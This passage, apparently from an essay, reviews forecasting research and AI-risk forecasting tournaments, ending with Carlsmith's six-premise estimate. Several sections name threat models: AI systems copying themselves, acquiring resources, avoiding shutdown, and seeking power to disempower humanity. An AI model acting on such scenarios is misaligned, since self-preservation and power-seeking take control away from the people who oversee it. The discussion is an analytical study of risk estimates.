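Karvetski and colleagues also sorted the explanations into nine equal groups by overall score. Forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the median of other recent forecasts on the same question. By the third group the gap was 0.04. After that the score hardly mattered, with a gain of 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern for individual forecasters was similar but less extreme, and their accuracy kept rising slightly through the highest group.

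A reader can therefore use a poor explanation to rule out a forecast, but explanations help much less in choosing between two well-argued forecasts. Most of the serious disagreement about AI risk is between well-argued forecasts. Nearly everyone who publishes a long case for 1% or for 50% has moved beyond gut feeling and vague generalities, and on this evidence the quality of their prose is little help in judging whose estimate is closer.

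### What impresses human readers

In the tournament's last season, volunteers on a separate platform rated the usefulness of explanations from the main platform on a five-point scale. They were unusually well placed to do this because they had already forecast the same questions and had the project's checklist of good forecasting habits to judge the explanations against. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 explanations.

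The average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of a forecast, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score on the same explanations. Ratings correlated much more strongly with an explanation's length (0.62, using the square root of the word count), although length had essentially no relation to accuracy. Raters also gave a lot of credit for facts, more than was warranted once other features were taken into account, and they barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast. Agreement between raters was low, with an average correlation of 0.33 between any two.

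The comparison with the language model is a little unfair to the humans. The model saw the volunteer's probability and the raters did not, so only the model could check whether the words matched the number, which was among the most useful signs of accuracy. The raters also did better when judging people instead of single forecasts, where their correlation with accuracy was 0.40 and the model's was 0.50. In the newer experiment, human ratings of an explanation's helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the model's score did, at 0.19 against 0.16. Human readers can therefore detect some signs of accuracy, but length was again the best predictor of their ratings, at 0.53.

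Readers gave heavy weight to the length of a particular argument in the tournament, though its length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of that forecast. People who habitually wrote more did tend to be somewhat more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they were keener. Someone listening to a debate about AI therefore has reason to doubt that a long, technical argument must lead to a good estimate. The rated explanations averaged 133 words, so nobody knows how far this extends to a report of a hundred pages. It would be surprising if people judged length better there, since most readers of such a report have never made a forecast on the question and have no checklist.

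### Small, frequent changes

A person's past accuracy is a better guide to their future accuracy than anything in the text they write. When Karvetski and colleagues used information from one season to predict who would be accurate in the next, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70. The typical size of a person's revisions did about as well as their written reasoning, at 0.57 against 0.55. The result for revisions matters for questions like AI risk, because readers can see how someone revises from a series of published estimates long before the question resolves.

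Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied these revisions in *Small steps to accuracy*. Their main sample was 515 of the project's volunteers who worked alone and had changed a forecast on at least ten questions. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. The 175 superforecasters they examined separately made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

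They split the 515 volunteers at the median on both measures, using half of each person's questions to classify them and the other half to score them. The scores here are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, and a higher figure for resolution is better:

| Changes | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 | 0.023 | 0.17 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
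| Large and frequent | 0.37 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| Small and frequent | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts were better on every measure. About 85% of their advantage over the bottom group came from resolution, the part of accuracy that depends on telling which events will happen. Calibration courses rarely improve resolution.

The data don't support advising forecasters to move in small steps. People who made small changes were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started out no better than anyone else but became more accurate than others as the question went on. Atanasov and colleagues tested the advice by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes made final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by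 20 to 30% made final forecasts 0.3% better, and about two-thirds of people would have done better with larger changes.

Volunteers randomly assigned to training also made changes 12% smaller than untrained volunteers did, though nobody had told them to. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the trained volunteers may have had less to correct because they started from base rates. Volunteers who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did.

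Small revisions were also most clearly linked to accuracy on questions where timing mattered and the event did not happen, which made up 73% of the total. On the other questions, the link was about a third as strong and could have been chance, although fewer people had answered enough of them to test it well. Someone who raises their estimate of AI risk by a point or two a year is behaving like the best forecasters in a tournament where the world mostly stayed as it was. If AI develops in sudden jumps, the same habit could leave their estimate far out of date.

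### Whether beliefs move too much

Researchers can also check a forecaster's revisions against Bayes' rule without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. A consistent person's expected future credence equals their present one. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show that this principle limits how much a person's beliefs should move in total.

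A forecast's movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and its uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent Bayesian who eventually learns the answer, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

The chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, for example, starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the total movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should.

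By the same calculation, someone who starts with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe has an initial uncertainty of 0.09. A single swing from 10% to 40% is a movement of 0.3 squared, also 0.09. So one alarming week can produce as much movement as a consistent person should expect over the whole life of the question. One such swing doesn't show that someone is inconsistent, because some consistent people will happen to move a lot. On the simplest version of the test, the person would have to swing between 10% and 40% about twenty times before an observer could reject consistency with 95% confidence. The test works much better on many people or many questions at once.

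In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, who made 593,218 forecasts on 291 events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. About 64% of forecasters showed too much movement, and this tendency seemed to be a stable trait. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Prices on a large sports betting market came much closer to the Bayesian standard, with an excess of about 5%, or 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

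Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of this test and found that the excess movement came mostly from people who made large changes. Those who made small ones were close to the Bayesian standard. This is compatible with their other finding, that most people would have done better to move further, because excess movement can come from starting out too confident as well as from overreacting to news. Suppose someone says 5% when the evidence justifies 20%, and then learns the answer. One time in five they have to move 95 points, and their average movement is 0.18, nearly four times the 0.05 expected of a Bayesian who starts at 5%. They reacted correctly to the news but were too confident at the start. A volunteer could have started out too confident and then been slow to correct it.

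In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If that holds for AI, people will make too much of each product launch and interview, and too little of a result that should change their minds. Telling them to update more, or less, would fix one mistake and worsen the other.

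A person can fail the test badly and still be perfectly calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who remembers only the latest piece of evidence. That person's beliefs keep swinging, but each forecast is right given the evidence they remember.

### How often top forecasters calculate

Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that many superforecasters know Bayes' theorem and could use it, but seldom do the calculation. In their view, the theorem's central idea matters more, which is to move gradually towards the truth in proportion to the evidence. Scott Alexander's review of the book on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, gave the same account.

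The tournament's explanations fit that account, at least for forecasters in general. Karvetski and colleagues found some statistical reasoning in only 19% of them, while 77% contained an argument about causes. People can calculate without writing it down, and an explanation of 35 words has little room for a likelihood ratio. Still, there is little sign that the project's volunteers became accurate through explicit Bayesian arithmetic. People can benefit from the idea without doing the calculation, and presumably without learning the vocabulary.

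### How much precision is worth

Every volunteer in the tournament had to give a number, and this preserved information that broader categories would have lost. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to coarse categories like those officials and pundits use, then measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

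With three categories, for example, which correspond roughly to low, moderate and high confidence, they replaced every forecast above 67% with 83%, the middle of the range. Two categories correspond to an analyst who says only "we judge that this will happen" or that it won't. They also tried seven categories of equal width and the seven unequal ones in US intelligence guidelines, which have narrow bands for the remote and the almost certain. These are the average losses in accuracy:

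| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, from US guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Seven, equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 15% | 562% |

The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their scores were so close to zero. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounded into the lowest of three categories, it becomes 17%, with a squared error of 0.028. The error is about 70 times as large, but the absolute increase is small. The median losses for superforecasters were much lower, at 55% for three categories and 142% for two, but rounding still did the most damage to the most accurate forecasters.

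Everyone else gained a lot in accuracy from using numbers instead of vague words, but little from using very fine numbers. Rounding forecasts to seven well-chosen categories kept more than 99% of the average forecaster's accuracy, and about three-quarters of all forecasts were already multiples of five. So the evidence supports asking people whether they mean 10% or 40%, but gives much less reason to care whether an ordinary forecaster says 40% or 43%.

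Precision may matter more for rare events. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains were especially large for such events, which are the subject of many disagreements about AI. The lowest band in the US guidelines runs from 1% to 5%, so two people could fall in the same band even if one thought catastrophe five times as likely as the other. But the evidence that forecasters can tell such probabilities apart comes from questions that closed 76 days later on average, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't settle whether this holds over several years. All the forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers later made less precise, so the study didn't compare them with people who gave words. It shows that coarse language loses information that forecasters have, but not whether having to state a number makes anyone think better.

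### Communities that speak the language

If fluency in Bayesian vocabulary improved judgment, we should be able to see the effect in the communities that use it most. People discussing this question cite three kinds of data, but self-selection weakens all of them.

The Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit behind the credence game, has surveyed people before its workshops and again about a year later. The follow-up relied on participants' own reports of things like well-being and personality, and had no randomly assigned comparison group. People who pay for several days of lessons in reasoning are usually trying to change something about their lives, and some would have changed it without the workshop. Those who found the workshop useless may also be less likely to answer the follow-up survey. Even a large improvement on these measures would not show whether anyone's forecasts got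 better.

LessWrong's reader surveys come closer, since they have asked readers to answer a factual question and give the probability that their answer is right, which can be scored. But a survey with one such question is a weaker test than one might expect from the number of respondents, because a trick question will make them look overconfident as a group and an easy one will make them look underconfident. Respondents are also volunteers, and regular readers who enjoy calibration exercises are probably the most likely to take part.

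Scott Alexander's yearly prediction contest on his blog Astral Codex Ten is the most demanding of the three. Entrants give probabilities for dozens of events in the coming year, and the organisers score them once the year is over. A good result is evidence that an entrant can forecast, especially if they repeat it. It is poor evidence that Bayesian vocabulary made them good at it, because people keen enough to enter a forecasting contest might have done well without that vocabulary.

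A more informative comparison would use the same questions to score blog readers who know the vocabulary well and people of similar education who follow the news as closely but never learned it. The two groups would still differ in whatever led one of them to the blog. Only randomly assigning people to lessons would remove that difference, and the lessons would have to teach the vocabulary alone, without base rates, feedback or forecasting practice.

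## Superforecasters and AI specialists on the same questions

Nobody has tested experimentally whether training in Bayesian vocabulary improves judgment on AI risk. In two studies, however, people with strong forecasting records and specialists in AI and its dangers answered the same questions, including whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Participants had to state probabilities and could revise them. The studies show whether the two groups come to agree about AI when they argue at length, and one also shows whether the more accurate forecasters are more or less worried. Neither study randomly assigned anyone to Bayesian training, so neither can show its effect.

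### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

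The tournament included 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some with answers due within three years and others not until 2100. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

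The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the distant questions, so on those they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. This gives participants a reason to take other people's views seriously, but correctly predicting a widely shared view earns the same score whether or not that view is right.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the tournament's medians for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years:

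| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other threats too, but the gap was much wider for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between superforecasters and AI specialists did not materially change either side's views. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing weak evidence about the distant future.

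It would be puzzling if superforecasters didn't move at all after learning the experts' estimates, because another informed person's estimate is evidence. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% learns that AI experts are typically at 3%. If she thinks they are twice as likely to give that estimate when the danger is real as when it isn't, she should move to about 0.8%. She can consistently stay at 0.38% only if she thinks their opinion carries no information, or if she already knew it and had allowed for it. It was publicly known in 2022 that some AI researchers were worried, so many superforecasters may have allowed for this before they took part.

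### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

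| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030. On the 0-to-1 scale, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.977 squared, or about 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets about 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups did far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50%.

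The two Brier scores look similar because both forecasts were far below 100%, but Bayes' rule shows a larger difference. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an observer who was undecided about which group understood AI progress better should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. The ratios for the other three results are between about 2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four gives 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive.

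But multiplying the four ratios repeats the mistake of counting five newspaper reports of one resignation as five pieces of evidence. All four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who underestimated that was likely to get all four wrong. Together, the results are much closer to one result with a ratio of 3 or 4 than to four independent ones. They are also evidence about who understood the speed of AI progress, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether fast progress ends in catastrophe.

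The superforecasters' underestimate has some bearing on their view of the danger. When they assumed that AI as capable as people, or AI that transforms the economy, would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to over 1.5%. That is still well below the experts' 3%.

### Equal accuracy overall

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

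The experts' forecasts on green technology help explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but only about as accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists' general optimism about how quickly a technology will develop could produce both results, so the experts' greater accuracy on AI may owe less to knowledge of AI than it seems.

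Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The medians of everyone's forecasts were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but they did not beat the trend rule either. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change scores perfectly in every year without a catastrophe, but it would make the same forecast the day before one. A forecaster can therefore score well on such questions without any insight into the risk of extinction. The finding about medians is more useful to someone who has to act on forecasts. On questions like these, a group's median estimate is a better guide than one persuasive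 person's number. For the risk of extinction from AI, though, the median depends on which group is asked.

### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

People who defend low estimates of AI risk often cite the superforecasters' record, and people who defend high ones can now cite the experts' better forecasts of AI progress. Both arguments depend on the assumption that people who are more accurate on questions we can check also tend to hold a particular view of AI risk. The tournament allowed a direct test of this assumption because the same people had answered those questions and estimated AI risk.

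The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The best evidence that training improves judgment comes from the Good Judgment Project, and it concerns accuracy over months. Forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions gave estimates of AI extinction risk that were spread across the range, so we can't say which way a person's estimate should move as their short-run accuracy improves. If the more accurate forecasters had clustered around a low or high figure, there would be some reason to think that training which improves short-run accuracy also improves estimates of extinction risk.

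Forecasting skill may still help over long periods despite this result, because several features of the tournament would hide a real link. With only 38 questions, luck had a large influence on individual scores, which pulls correlations towards zero. All the participants were already skilled, and a correlation is harder to detect when skill varies less. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak link.

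Accuracy on AI questions might be more informative than general accuracy, but there is very little data on it. The four AI results above are almost a single question about language models, so a person's score on them mostly reflects whether they happened to expect fast progress in 2022.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, a Bayesian comparison will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

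### Two months of structured argument

Rosenberg and colleagues collected explanations for the stalemate from readers of the tournament's first results. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that team discussion seemed to decline as the tournament went on.

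The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out whether better conditions would help. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these concerned participants. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records.

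Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and started discussions on a private forum. The project also included three sessions with outside specialists, some of them from the AI company DeepMind.

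The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. These were the estimates:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
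| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their average fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction. Five raised their estimates, not counting corrections of typing errors, and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with that shift. GPT-4 had just come out, politicians and the public were starting to take notice, and three of the six said policy responses had made them more hopeful. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe that met the definition, and one gave no reason.

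Odds give a better sense of how far apart the groups were. At the start, the median concerned participant's odds of an AI catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's. To close that gap, the sceptic would have needed evidence about 330 times as probable if AI was heading for catastrophe as if it wasn't. By the end, the ratio was still about 210.

Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the tournament's stalemate was not due to lack of effort or understanding. In a survey afterwards, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in terms close to those the other side used. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project, pointed out that the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right, is missing from the sceptics' version. Summarising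 an argument is also a fairly easy test of understanding, since someone can state an argument correctly without seeing why anyone would find it convincing.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would make the largest expected difference to someone's estimate for 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The participants then forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each, and four in about an hour each.

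For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule that a person's expected future credence must equal their present one. They dropped about 2% of the responses as inconsistent.

This exercise was the closest either study came to having people apply Bayes' rule to AI risk. The rule also limited how far the sceptics could expect any crux to move them, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%.

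The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant put the probability at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

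Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair of participants whose result on this question was the median for all 121 possible pairs. They call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

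The gap between them would widen from 22.7 points to about 30 if the answer were yes, and narrow to about 19 if it were no. Combining their views gives a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all of the reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried if the answer were no.

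These figures imply that Yael weighted a yes with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and Blake with one of about 1.1. Their odds of catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly 150. The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes very unlikely.

Individual participants did find questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. For a typical concerned participant, the most useful question was about as informative as one with a 20% chance of lowering their estimate from 25% to 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to 30%. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Several popular questions, such as whether American economic growth would reach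 4% a year, made no difference to the median participant's estimate in either group.

Some answers would have moved people on the same side in opposite directions. The organisers asked about world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070, far above any rate in history. Ten participants said this would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. The concerned group itself split six to five. Those who would raise their estimate saw such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, while those who would lower it thought it would mean people had learned to control AI well enough to profit from it.

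People's answers were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such incidents would raise their estimate to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below where they had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People need these likelihoods to update on evidence, and an hour's reflection was enough to change whether the incidents raised or lowered the median estimate.

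### Whose opinion counts as evidence

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would have learned most if the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of AI extinction rose to at least 5%. The concerned group would have learned most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate would drop from 25% to 6%.

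Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said that it would make no difference to them if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their reasons did not convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later. In Bayesian terms, he gave their change of mind a likelihood ratio of 1. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than to alignment researchers doing so.

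Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something important had happened, though the researchers can't rule out simple deference. Either way, the finding helps explain the result of the 2022 tournament. People have no reason to update on a confident estimate from the other side if they believe that side's estimates don't track the truth. The two sides can then disagree indefinitely without anyone breaking the rules of probability.

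### Different priors, failure to update, or deeper disagreement

One explanation for the continued disagreement is that the two sides had different priors and saw little new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar point when they note that discussions and online comments contain few new facts about what AI will do. People who already know an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. If so, both sides could have reasoned perfectly and still disagreed, and the remedy would be to wait for evidence.

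Different priors can't fully explain the disagreement, however. Two people who differ only in their priors should agree about how strongly a given event would count for or against catastrophe. These participants often disagreed about that, and in the case of economic growth, even about whether it would count for or against. When people interpret events differently, events will resolve their disagreement slowly, if at all.

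Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because there was less risk of an embarrassing score. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people would be in the long run.

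The pattern of extreme forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The misjudgment of other people's views is better evidence because it could be checked. It suggests that some participants mistook their own circle's opinions for the general view. McCluskey similarly admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were intelligent people who thought recent AI advances were hype, and that he arrived unprepared to argue with them.

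The 2023 project shows imperfect updating more directly. Concerned participants often said that adopting particular policies would barely change their estimates. Within weeks, some of them had lowered their estimates substantially because politicians were taking AI more seriously, and one went from 60% to 30%. People who can't predict how they will respond to evidence are not following Bayes' rule closely. But the concerned group did change their estimates in response to news, so this example doesn't explain why argument didn't change them. A bias among believers in AI risk also doesn't explain why the sceptics' estimates stayed the same.

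Rosenberg and colleagues discuss one explanation at most length, which is that the two groups disagree more deeply about how the world works. They found surprisingly little dispute about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The groups disagreed about timing and about what powerful AI would lead to. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

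Each side also treated its own expected outcome as the default. Teshi, a participant in the concerned group, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group lists the things that must go right for it to survive. If four things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk is below 1%. If four things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 59%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which list to use.

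The two groups' lists reflected different starting comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

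Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post questioned whether this was a difference in outlook. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects or only about AI, in which case it could be special pleading. Another thought it followed from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while those who predict continuity can point to the record. A third accepted this but still doubted the concerned group's case, arguing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to be an exception.

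That last point would be stronger if the superforecasters had been more accurate about AI. They were chosen for their accuracy on questions where things mostly stayed the same, and they gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning an Olympiad gold, which it did three years later. However, the sceptics' distrust of long arguments doesn't depend on their forecasts of test scores, and the experts' overoptimism about hydrogen and carbon capture shows that specialists can overestimate how fast things will change.

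Of the three explanations, deeper disagreement best accounts for the details, especially the conflicting readings of the same event and the refusal to learn from the other side's experts. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody measured the participants' outlooks separately from their views on AI. "Worldview" is therefore partly a name for whatever the short-term questions failed to explain. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gives a more specific account by sorting the premises on both sides of the AI debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Most of the questions due by 2030 concern facts, while much of the argument between the sceptics and the concerned group was about causes, such as whether capable AI systems tend to develop goals that endanger people. To test whether the disagreement goes beyond AI, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest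 checking whether the same people would divide in the same way over other subjects that depend on long theoretical arguments.

The final medians of 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of about 170, so at least one of them was off by a factor of at least 13 from the probability that the evidence available in 2023 supported. Many of the participants were practised forecasters, and all of them had spent weeks stating conditional probabilities and examining the other side's case. But the two groups differed in profession, in whom they knew and trusted, and perhaps in temperament, since the sceptics put in more hours and were better at meeting deadlines. With so many differences and no random assignment, nobody can say how much training in Bayesian reasoning contributed to the better estimate or the worse one.

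## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith is worried about the danger, but he made one of the most careful calculations of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, put a probability on each, and arrived at about 5%. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which later paid for 21 superforecasters to go through the same premises.

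### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| By 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Product so far |
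|---|---|---|
| *Timelines:* people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| *Incentives:* there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| *Alignment difficulty:* APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| *Damage:* some APS systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
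| *Disempowerment:* nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| *Catastrophe:* this loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith can multiply his six probabilities, all of them his own judgments, because each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and a longer chain repeats the step. Bayes' rule follows from this product rule, but his calculation doesn't use a prior or a likelihood ratio.

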